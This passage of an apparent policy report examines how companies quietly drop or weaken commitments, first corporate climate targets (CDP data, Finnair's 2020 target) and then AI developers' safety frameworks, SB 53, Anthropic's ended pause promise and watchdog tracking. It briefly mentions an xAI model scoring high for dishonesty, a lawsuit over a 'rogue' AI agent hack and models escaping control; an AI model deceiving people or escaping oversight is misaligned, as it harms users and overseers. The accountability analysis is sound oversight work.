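| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

A company with any failed target counted as failed, regardless of its other targets. A company counted as disappeared only if it had no achieved or failed targets.

These rules could make the number of disappearances too low. A company that met one target and stopped reporting on another counts as a success, and the researchers excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether. The number could also be too high, because the researchers used only CDP answers to identify disappearances. They read the sustainability reports of the failed companies but not those of the other 320, so a company that disclosed a miss only in its own report would still count as disappeared.

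### Two kinds of disappearance

Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies silently removed their targets, perhaps after realizing they would probably miss them, while others replaced them with more ambitious targets that had later end dates. The researchers don't estimate how many companies are in each group. A company could be in both, since a tougher target for 2030 is also a convenient replacement for a 2020 target that the company is behind on.

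To find out whether companies would have met the targets that disappeared, the researchers compared the companies' reported 2020 emissions with the levels they had promised. They could do this only for absolute targets, because the output figures needed to check intensity targets were not available. Of the companies they could check, 63.2% would have missed their targets. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that the calculation covered 117 companies, so about 74 would have missed and 43 would have met their targets.

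By comparison, only 12% of the 721 companies that disclosed an outcome had missed their targets. If the 63.2% figure held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 would have missed their targets, or 28% instead of the 8.5% that reported doing so. This rough estimate suggests that the disclosed outcomes greatly understate the failure rate, though companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

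Only 15% of the 320 companies stopped reporting in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances. Companies whose targets disappeared were more likely than those that met their targets to have been behind schedule in earlier years, with the schedule based on steady progress toward the target.

Companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions through measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power about as fast as companies that achieved their targets. This is compatible with the 63.2% figure, because a growing company can make real savings and still exceed an absolute emissions limit. A missing target is therefore not good evidence that a company did nothing.

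### More disappearances where disclosure was mandatory

One might expect targets to disappear less often in countries that require companies to publish environmental information. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite.

| Companies based in countries with | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory environmental disclosure (750 companies) | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| No mandatory environmental disclosure (291 companies) | 71% | 7% | 22% |

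The researchers suggest that companies under such rules may face more pressure to succeed, which makes admitting failure more damaging and quietly dropping a target more attractive. They compare this to companies that leave the stock market to avoid financial regulation. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may report success more loosely, in which case some of the 71% would fail a careful check.

Another possible explanation is that a law can require companies to publish their emissions without requiring them to report what became of an old target. The comparison doesn't separate these two kinds of rule or adjust for other differences between countries. Targets disappeared at 22% of US companies and 35% of EU companies, so the pattern may partly reflect some other difference between the two regions. The result is a reason to doubt that general disclosure rules are enough, but it doesn't show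 that they cause targets to disappear.

Targets disappeared less often in countries with more press freedom and among companies whose emissions received more media attention. Disappearances were common in heavily polluting industries. In the energy sector, only two companies reported a failure, while about 39% had a target that disappeared.

### Who admitted failure, and who reported it

All 88 companies that missed their targets had reported the shortfall to CDP. Jiang and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of them, and 52 of these companies (two-thirds) didn't acknowledge the failure in their reports. Of the other 26, 16 acknowledged it explicitly, with words such as "failed" or "missed". In the remaining ten reports, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves.

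The media covered only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, all of which had acknowledged the failure in their sustainability reports. They also covered only 48 of the 633 companies that succeeded. Those 48 included every company that issued a press release about its success, which suggests that journalists mostly reported what companies brought to them.

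The researchers searched for certain words in headlines published before 2022, so they would have missed an article that mentioned a failed target only in its body. Their search terms for failure included "miss" and "short of" but not "scrap", "drop" or "replace", which a journalist would be more likely to use about an abandoned target. The finding that nobody covered a disappearance is therefore weaker than the finding about failures. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier summary of the work by Lu, Kim and Jiang, reported only 14 news articles about successes, but the number of covered failures was three in both versions.

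### Did failure cost anything?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether share prices reacted to three events: CDP's release of the 2020 data to investors on 11 October 2021, the publication of sustainability reports by companies that had failed to meet their targets, and news coverage of target outcomes. For each event they measured the three-day abnormal return, the part of a share's gain or loss that ordinary market movements don't explain. They found no significant reaction in returns or trading volume.

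They also compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, using environmental scores from two rating agencies, the tone of media coverage and the number of environmental shareholder proposals before and after the outcomes came out. Neither the companies that missed their targets nor those whose targets had disappeared did significantly worse on any of these measures.

The study may have been too small to detect an effect. Only 88 companies missed their targets, and the test of shareholder proposals covered only US companies, 16 of which had missed theirs. The data also end in 2021, a few months after investors received the outcomes, so they would not show a slower response from shareholders or rating agencies.

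The researchers tested four other explanations for the lack of a penalty:

- **Investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports.** The researchers looked for responses to the figures released in 2018 and 2019 and found none that could explain the result.
- **Observers forgave companies that had aimed high.** Companies with ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. When the researchers separated ambitious from unambitious failures, the only penalty they found was a lower score from the rating agency MSCI for companies that missed unambitious targets.
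- **Observers blamed the pandemic.** The result was similar without the industries whose revenue had changed most.
- **Emissions don't matter much in some industries.** The result was similar among heavy emitters alone.

These tests make the alternatives less likely, but most of them are based on even fewer failures than the main analysis, so they can't exclude a modest effect.

Announcing a target, by contrast, appeared to bring benefits. The media covered the original announcements of 89 companies and the outcomes of 51. After announcing, companies had significantly better long-term media sentiment and higher environmental scores from both rating agencies, though their share prices did not react. Some of this improvement may have come from other environmental work companies began at the same time. Still, if a company gains from setting a target and loses nothing by missing it, it has a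 reason to set targets it doesn't expect to meet. NewClimate Institute, a climate policy research group, cited the study in October 2025 when it argued that the current system "rewards ambition over action."

There is one sign that this may already be happening. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, and the researchers suggest that these companies may have noticed the lack of accountability. But the first companies to adopt a voluntary practice are often the ones already doing well, which would produce the same pattern.

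Kraft Heinz and FedEx both lost value after headlines reported that they had missed a target. Their abnormal returns were −5.8% and −4.2% from one day before the article to ten days after it. Both also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These two cases don't establish that the coverage caused the losses, because other news can move a company's shares over a period that long. They do raise the concern that publicity falls mainly on companies that admit failure. FedEx also helped others by explaining that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, a problem that trade publications took up.

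### Finnair's target for 2020

Jiang and colleagues' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies, so readers can't check how any particular disappeared target was classified. Columbia News Service found its own example in Finnair, which announced in 2017 that it would cut its carbon emissions intensity to 17% below the 2013 level by 2020.

Finnair was open about its difficulties at first. Its *Sustainability Report 2019*, published in February 2020, called the target "unreachable". The company had achieved a cut of 8.8% and expected to reach 12% or 13% by the end of 2020. It blamed the shortfall on growing faster than the market and on changes to its schedule for replacing aircraft. The explanation was on page 20, while the foreword gave a more flattering figure, a 27.4% cut since 2005.

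In a March 2020 press release, Finnair said it would halve its net emissions from 2019 levels by the end of 2025 and become carbon neutral by 2045. The release didn't mention the 17% target. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, covered the new goals, which Finnair called part of "the most ambitious sustainability strategy in the aviation industry".

The new targets were bigger, but they measured something different. The old target covered the carbon dioxide that Finnair's aircraft emitted per tonne carried, while the new ones covered net emissions, so the company could count reductions it paid for elsewhere. Finnair said in the press release that the EU's emissions trading scheme and an international offsetting scheme would be essential to halving its net emissions.

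Finnair's 2020 annual report lists the company's new environmental targets but not the old 17% target. Columbia News Service found no mention of the old target in that year's financial statements either. Finnair also said in the annual report that its sustainability targets would "remain unchanged" despite the pandemic. That was true of the goals it had set in March, but a new reader would not learn from the list that Finnair had also had a target for 2020.

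The result can be calculated from Finnair's own figures. If 785 grams in 2019 was 8.8% below the 2013 level, the 2013 level was about 861 grams and the target was about 714. In 2020 Finnair emitted 949 grams, roughly 10% more than in 2013. The pandemic was largely responsible, because Finnair filled only 63% of its passenger capacity that year, down from almost 82%. But the company would have missed the target even without the pandemic, according to its own forecast.

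"Disappeared" overstates what happened to Finnair's target. The company publicly predicted that it would miss the target, explained why, and published the data needed to calculate the outcome. But it seems not to have stated the final result alongside the original promise.

In October 2024, Finnair changed its goals again. It replaced carbon neutrality by 2045 with net-zero emissions by 2050, and set a new target of cutting emissions intensity by 34.5% between 2023 and 2033. It explained both decisions in an article on its website but didn't mention its promise to halve net emissions by 2025, which had 14 months left. *Finnair redefines its climate commitments, pushes back net-zero target date*, published in the trade publication Biobased Diesel, did mention the promise and also noted that the new target amounts to an absolute cut of only about 13%.

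Finnair's *Our targets and commitments* currently lists the goals for 2033 and 2050. Finnair has also disclosed that its emissions rose in 2025, but it may still have met its 2025 target, because that target allowed offsets. A tracker should look for a net emissions figure for 2025 compared with the 2019 level.

### Retreats that companies announced

Other companies have withdrawn or postponed climate targets openly, years before the deadline.

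| Company | Old target | New position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air New Zealand, July 2024 | 28.9% cut by 2030, including a 16.3% drop in absolute emissions | No 2030 target, but still net zero by 2050 | Solutions are costly and scarce |
| Finnair, October 2024 | Carbon neutral by 2045 | Net zero by 2050 | Weaker finances after the pandemic, the closure of Russian airspace and less reliance on offsets |
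| Neste, December 2025 | Zero emissions by 2035, half by 2030 | 80% cut by 2040, half by 2035 | The necessary investments are "currently not realistic" |

Air New Zealand and Finnair both depend on new aircraft and sustainable aviation fuel to cut emissions, and they can't produce either themselves. ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target* quotes a tourism researcher who concluded that reducing aviation emissions is "an impossible task" with current technology. Finnair expects sustainable fuel to provide more than half of the cut it has promised for 2033, but it made up only 0.2% of the airline's fuel in 2023.

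Finnair's argument about offsets has some merit. Its old goal relied largely on paying for reductions elsewhere, while the Science Based Targets initiative doesn't let airlines count offsets toward their near-term targets. A later date with fewer offsets could therefore require Finnair to cut more of its own emissions. According to FlightGlobal, Finnair also notes that it set the 2045 goal in 2019, before the pandemic and the war in Ukraine disrupted its long-haul network.

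Neste, which has retreated from its climate targets, is the world's leading producer of biofuels, the kind of fuel the airlines need. According to S&P Global, its original dates relied on phasing out crude oil at its Porvoo refinery in Finland, a plan it has since delayed. Outsiders can check this fairly specific explanation by finding out whether the refinery still uses crude oil. "Not realistic" is harder to assess without knowing what the investments would cost and what else Neste could do with the money.

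All three companies are in aviation or supply its fuel, where cutting emissions is unusually difficult, so their cases are weak evidence of how openly companies in other industries abandon targets. But they show that a company can drop a prominent target publicly and explain why, instead of waiting for people to forget it. The Science Based Targets initiative had approved Air New Zealand's target as ambitious enough when the company set it, but this didn't guarantee that the company would keep it.

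Many more targets will soon reach their end dates. The initiative had approved the targets of 1,859 companies by the end of 2022 and more than 8,500 by 2025, and 2030 is a common end date. Anyone who repeats the study for 2030 should search company announcements as well as CDP answers, because under the rules Jiang and colleagues used, Air New Zealand's target would count as disappeared if the airline stopped reporting on it to CDP, even though its withdrawal made international news.

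## The reasons given for changes, and how to test them

Companies that announce they are weakening a safety commitment usually give a reason, and some laws now require AI developers to give one. A reason can be true and still not explain the change. Readers can test a reason by checking whether it applies to the exact commitment that changed, whether anything happened to make it true now, and whether the new text does what the company says it does.

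### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it if the company trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

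SB 53 doesn't define a material modification or specify what a justification must contain. It doesn't require the company to mark the changes or keep the old version online. A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds and outside assessment, but the law sets few minimum standards and lets the company choose the approach. So a company that expects to break one of its own rules can apparently loosen the rule first, as long as it publishes the new text and a reason.

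Another provision of SB 53, which might apply to a misleading changelog, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might violate it by describing a requirement as unchanged after loosening it. Leaving the change out would be harder to challenge. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

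The EU's code of practice asks for slightly more. According to Zhu, companies that sign it must include a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the act its final form, copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A state financial regulator will be able to write further rules, which might define a material modification. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier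 AI Developers* (2026) that both state laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

California has begun to act against one developer, though apparently not over a framework revision. In late September 2026, the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Scripps News' *California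 AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describe the suit similarly. The allegation of deceptive safety claims could make companies more careful about what they publish, but no state appears to have penalized a company yet for failing to justify a change to its framework.

### Explaining a change and listing it

Readers can learn from a justification why a framework changed, but they may not learn which promises changed. Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework illustrates the difference. The middle entry below is Microsoft's own, and the other two are invented.

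| Duty | Text that would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Justify the change (California, New York) | "Our review process now reflects new legal requirements." |
| State how and why the framework changed (EU code) | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| List each change and its direction (proposed) | "We will discuss improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six. This is weaker." |

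Zhu proposes the last of these duties, which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic comes close in its compliance framework, where it promises a changelog as well as the justification California requires. But it has withdrawn the older versions that readers would need to check the changelog.

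Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply with the proposal in form only, for instance by publishing a redline that marks hundreds of edits without identifying the important ones. Yet Zhu also argues that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. That doesn't fit the proposal's wording, because a redline shows both texts without indicating whether a promise became weaker.

Companies would also have to classify their own changes. Zhu codes a mixed change as a weakening, but a company would probably prefer to call it an improvement. A regulator would need to write a rule for mixed changes and check some of the companies' classifications.

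A duty to list changes might also discourage specific promises. A company that promises "appropriate testing" will have fewer changes to report than one that promises four particular tests. Listing relaxed security measures could also help a thief. SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents for security reasons, so a new duty could include the same exception.

The work of listing every change is a weaker objection. Meta's 2026 revision would have needed a long list, with 81 changes, but Meta's staff had to write those changes anyway. The evidence that a list would help is limited, because Zhu's comparison of lists and essays covers only eight revisions. The case for a list rests mainly on the common-sense point that readers can't evaluate a change they don't know about. A list wouldn't replace the justification, since readers need both to judge a revision.

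### "Our rivals won't do the same"

Anthropic relied heavily on this reason when it ended its general promise to pause in February 2026. Its argument, as it appears in the announcement and in Williams and Freund's account of the policy, has five steps:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. Some safeguards for very capable models are so demanding that a company adopting them alone would have to slow down or stop.
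3. If its rivals carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead.
4. The careful company would lose what the policy calls its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit."
5. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe, so the strongest safeguards should apply to the whole industry.

Anthropic writes that it had always expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. In its view, this failed because test results were ambiguous and because governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. A good reason for a revision should identify something that has changed, and the shift in government priorities was a change since 2023.

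The first step is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone build a weapon. A criminal refused by Anthropic's model can use the rival's, so Anthropic's safeguards prevent less harm. But suppose two companies each run a model that has a 1% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The second company has nearly doubled the danger, and the first company's recklessness doesn't justify that. Anthropic could reply that it reduces the risk from other companies' models by continuing to compete, but that is much harder to check.

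Rivals' published frameworks give the argument mixed support. According to the *AI Safety Index*, by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pledges to pause. But when Anthropic made its change, OpenAI's framework still called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. So at least one major rival had a related promise in writing, though nobody could be sure OpenAI would keep it.

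Later events show that short delays are possible. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic delayed a model in November. But we can't tell from either case whether a company could survive a pause of a year or more, which is closer to what Anthropic feared.

The argument also doesn't cover everything Anthropic dropped. Keeping a public list of worrying capabilities would hardly have slowed the company down. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic made no clear promise to pause if its existing ASL-3 protections failed. Anthropic says it put those protections in place alone and at reasonable cost.

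### "The rule gave us bad incentives"

Anthropic's other main argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic decided whether its own models had crossed a threshold, and crossing a high one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, which could mislead the public about the risk.

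Ambiguous tests make the problem worse because a company under pressure can sincerely settle on the convenient interpretation of mixed evidence, whereas it would have to lie to avoid the consequence of a clear result. Anthropic's solution was to remove much of the automatic penalty and publish regular Risk Reports. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop work should find it easier to be honest.

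This is a plausible account of how people behave, and it fits what happened in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold just as it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. But a company that wanted to escape an inconvenient rule would have removed it then too, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

A better test is whether Anthropic became more candid afterward. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of research, based partly on what it expected from future models. The old policy tied a similar threshold to much stricter safeguards, so this admission might have been harder to make before the change. But Anthropic had another reason to be candid, because the admission appeared in a stock-market filing and companies can be sued for misleading investors.

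Some of the old incentive to understate danger also remains, because a model that meets the threshold can still trigger a delay or an outside review in some circumstances. The same temptation will arise if reporting high risk leads to protests or new laws. If nobody reacts, a company can report honestly with few consequences for itself, but the report may achieve little.

The argument also doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the penalty. Any rule with a penalty gives people a reason not to admit they broke it, and the usual remedy is to let someone else decide whether they did. Anthropic could have kept the pause and asked independent experts to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. The company argues that no well-established organizations can yet do broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organizations would encourage people to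 create them.

### Williams and Freund's verdict

Williams and Freund largely accept the argument about rivals but object to how Anthropic used it. They argue that under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A real pause would also have been a believable warning, and might have persuaded governments to solve the problem Anthropic describes. A written report that risks are too high is unlikely to have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway.

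They also argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign hard for regulation. They saw Anthropic do some of this, but less than its stated reasoning implied it should. This objection tests Anthropic's conduct rather than its wording. Whether it lobbies for or against strong rules binding all developers is evidence of whether it means what it says about rivals.

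The critics' most practical objection is that Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind its rivals. It could have set a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic's argument about rivals doesn't explain why version 3.0 lacks these commitments.

Finally, they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Later revisions were mixed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened, while Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models. xAI weakened its framework in June. Nothing in these revisions shows that Anthropic's decision caused them.

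Williams and Freund nevertheless conclude that dropping the promise openly and explaining why was the best of Anthropic's three options. They think this is better than keeping a promise that the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

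They may have overlooked a fourth option. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to pause for safeguards it considered unachievable and kept an unconditional one for safeguards it already had, which would have been equally honest about the company's limits. Their approval is also conditional, since they say the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

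### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and at least one other company have included clauses about their rivals in their safety frameworks. These clauses differ in how easily outsiders can tell when they apply.

| Framework | What a rival must do first | What the company may then do | Was the clause announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its own safeguards | Not in the changelog |
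| OpenAI 2 | Release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | No specific event | Consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models | Not clearly |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Nothing | Continue without the strongest safeguards, except in certain competitive situations | Yes, in general terms |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because a release is a public event. OpenAI also said in its 2025 announcement it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An outsider could look for that public acknowledgment.

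Anthropic's older clause depended partly on a forecast about another company's unreleased models. Outsiders could seldom have checked that forecast, and Anthropic might have had trouble making it. Google DeepMind's clause is even looser. Zhu describes it as allowing the comparison with competitors to inform deployment decisions, so readers have no particular event to look for.

Because version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, Anthropic no longer needs permission to relax the stricter ones. This makes the policy more accurate about what the company will probably do, but it also means readers can't point to a moment when Anthropic invoked an exception.

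Such clauses can also reinforce one another. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weak ones, a third company can then cite both. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect but doesn't prevent it, since a company can lower its safeguards as its rivals do and still be slightly more protective than they are.

### "It proved infeasible"

Anthropic cites a RAND report to support its claim that some safeguards are out of reach. The report says that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

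This is good evidence about Level 5, but according to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was Level 4. Level 4 may also be too hard for one company to reach in time, and Anthropic offers the RAND quotation only to illustrate the scale of the challenge. Still, to know why Anthropic dropped the lower standard, a reader would need evidence about that standard, such as its cost or the steps that had failed.

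Companies also use "unrealistic" to mean "too expensive". Anthropic had promised to delete model weights in some security cases. Deleting files is easy, but the company would lose a valuable model. That may be an acceptable reason to drop the promise, but readers should judge it as a decision about cost.

### "The science isn't ready"

Anthropic gives an example from biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

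This explains well why the thresholds didn't create the agreement Anthropic had hoped for. It is a weaker reason for loosening safeguards, because uncertainty can also justify caution. Anthropic had previously applied stricter safeguards when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them.

Immature science also can't explain why Anthropic removed its watch list. The old policy created the list because measurement was poor, and used it for capabilities whose threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". Anthropic gave no reason for the removal, so its general remarks about testing may not cover this change.

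A reader can also check whether the company says what would lead it to restore the commitment. In 2017, NHTSA described privacy and ethics as areas for further research but set no date or condition for returning to them.

### "It moved to another document"

A reader can test this reason by finding the new passage and comparing its wording with the old one. Anthropic's commitments on security audits are an example, although Anthropic didn't tell readers it had moved them.

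The old policy called for plans to audit the company's security program and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include checks on a sample of its controls and regular tests by well-known outside experts. The compliance framework keeps the general idea, stating that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". That is firmer than an expectation, but it leaves out most of the detail, including the sample checks and the requirements for the experts.

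The reader should also check whether the new document was in force when the old promise ended and who can change that document. Companies clearly announced only two of the eight relocations that Zhu found.

### "We aligned it with regulation"

A company has to weaken its framework only if a law requires the change, not if the law sets a minimum that the framework already exceeds. The EU code set only a minimum when Microsoft cited regulation as a reason for changing its framework. SB 53 also sets only a minimum, requiring a company to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year.

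That phrase closely matches Google's change in April 2026, when it went from saying its framework "will be updated" yearly to saying it "will be reviewed" yearly. Google could reasonably say that the new wording matches California law, but the law didn't prevent the company from promising more.

A company can also revise a legally required document to match a voluntary one. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the automated-research threshold in its compliance framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. In the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic's stated reason is alignment with version 3.4 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers therefore have to consult that policy to find out why the threshold changed. In this case the policy does contain a real explanation, but a company could also cite each document as the reason for changing the other.

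### "We sharpened it"

A sharper rule should make it easier to agree on whether it applies. Suppose AI progress is running at 2.2 times its average pace from 2020 to 2024. Under Google DeepMind's old research threshold, most readers would agree that this counts as substantial acceleration, because the text gave a doubling as its example. The new text mentions only "historical rates", so readers could disagree about both the starting point and the size of the increase, which makes this threshold vaguer rather than "sharpened".

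The same word may still describe other parts of the revision accurately. Readers should test it against each threshold separately, and test "streamlined", "clarified" and "more focused" the same way. A shorter text may be easier to use but may also have lost the detail that let outsiders check it.

### When there is no reason

xAI gave no reasons for any of its revisions. Readers can often think of one, such as the fact that its old limit on dishonesty was too weak to be useful. But they shouldn't credit the company with an explanation it never gave, because they can't tell whether it was the real one. They also shouldn't treat silence as proof of a bad motive. The change remains unexplained, and if California's law applied to it, the missing justification may be a violation in itself.

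A long explanation can also leave some changes unexplained. Anthropic explained in depth why it ended its promise to pause, but gave no reason for removing its nuclear and radiological thresholds. A reader should therefore test the reason for each change, using the table below.

| Reason | Sound if | Incomplete if | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals won't do the same | Acting alone would be costly, and rivals' texts and conduct show they wouldn't follow | It also accompanies the loss of cheap commitments | Rivals already do the same |
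| Bad incentives | The rule distorted judgments, and later reports are more candid | The company still judges itself under similar pressure | Later reports reveal less |
| Infeasible | The evidence concerns the exact requirement dropped | The evidence concerns a harder requirement | A similar company meets the requirement |
| Immature science | A better test or a cautious default replaces the old rule | Nothing says when the rule might return | The company uses the same tests to declare its models safe |
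| Moved elsewhere | An equally strong promise took effect the same day | The new promise is looser or started later | No counterpart exists |
| Aligned with regulation | The law conflicts with the old promise | The law sets a minimum that the old promise exceeded | The law requires what the company dropped |
| Sharpened | Outsiders can apply the new text more consistently | Some parts are clearer and others vaguer | Outsiders have less to check than before |

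## Whether outsiders notice, and whether it costs anything

Weakening a promise hurts a company only if somebody notices, the news reaches people who care, and those people respond. Each step can fail separately. For example, a researcher may spot a change that no newspaper reports, or the change may be widely reported and the company still lose no customers.

### Measuring notice, coverage and cost

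To measure how quickly outsiders notice a dropped commitment, a researcher records the date of the change, the date someone outside the company first mentioned it publicly, and who that was. The mention has to identify the particular commitment, so a general complaint that a framework has become weaker doesn't count. The delay between the two dates is an upper limit, because someone may have pointed out the change earlier in a hard-to-find forum post.

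To measure coverage, the researcher counts the outlets that reported the specific change within a fixed period, such as thirty days, excluding reposts. The search terms should include neutral words such as "replaces" and "updates" as well as words for failure.

Cost is harder to measure because a company's fortunes change for many reasons. The usual approach is to compare the company with similar ones that changed nothing. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people trust a company before it weakens its framework and 50% do afterward, while trust in comparable companies falls from 58% to 54%. The estimated cost is the difference between the two falls:

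(60 − 50) − (58 − 54) = 6 percentage points

This assumes that trust in all the companies would otherwise have fallen equally. That assumption is hard to make about AI developers, because there are few of them and most of the large ones have revised their own frameworks.

### Who watches AI developers

In 2024 hardly any outsiders noticed when a revised framework dropped something. When sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, complained that people paid almost no attention to the contents of existing frameworks or to whether companies followed them. Several groups now read the frameworks closely, and different groups tend to notice different things.

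The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs two public trackers. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker checked whether the sixteen companies had kept their promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten had not fully kept it. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. A tracker like this can show that a company missed a deadline, but it isn't designed to find wording that a company later weakens.

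The other tracker, Watchtower, logs apparent violations of AI companies' policies and edits to those policies, including unannounced edits. Gallagher describes several of its findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A week after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, above the framework's limit of 50%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of a violation because the framework set a numerical limit, which xAI has since removed.

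In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and thezvi concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

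Most of Gallagher's examples concern rules that companies allegedly broke or reinterpreted, so Watchtower usefully complements Zhu's work on rules that companies rewrote. Gallagher does not mention Meta's unlabeled edit of March 2025 or OpenAI's weaker promise of outside access, though Watchtower may have logged them. Nobody appears to have compared Watchtower's log with Zhu's list of silent changes to see what share of them Watchtower catches.

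Researchers who score frameworks are slower but more thorough. About ten weeks after the revision, Stelling and colleagues documented that Google DeepMind had dropped the doubling from its research threshold, but they listed individual changes for only two companies.

Former employees can notice omissions much faster because they know which tests a company used to run. The day after OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted a complaint from Adler, a former employee, that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

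Current employees may know even earlier. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 of the company's policy in January 2025, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That was thirteen months before the public learned of it.

Specialist reporters also work quickly, but they usually depend on a company or a critic to tell them what changed. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered Anthropic's revision the week it came out and included an interview with Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist. It discussed the pause at length but did not discuss any of the smaller losses that Anthropic had left out of its account.

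### How long it took, and who reported it

The table compares six changes. "None known" means no news story about that specific change seems to have appeared before Zhu's study in September 2026.

| Change | Earliest known notice by outsiders | Delay | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ends its general promise to pause, February 2026 | Reporters, whom the company briefed | None | At least four outlets |
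| OpenAI narrows its tests of fine-tuned models, April 2025 | Adler | A day at most | Part of one *Fortune* story |
| Anthropic takes the White House commitments off its website, early 2025 | The Midas Project | About a week | Several stories |
| Google DeepMind drops the doubling, September 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | About ten weeks | None known |
| OpenAI weakens its promise of outside access, April 2025 | Zhu | About a year and a half | None known |
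| Meta narrows its framework's scope, March 2025 | Zhu | About a year and a half | None known |

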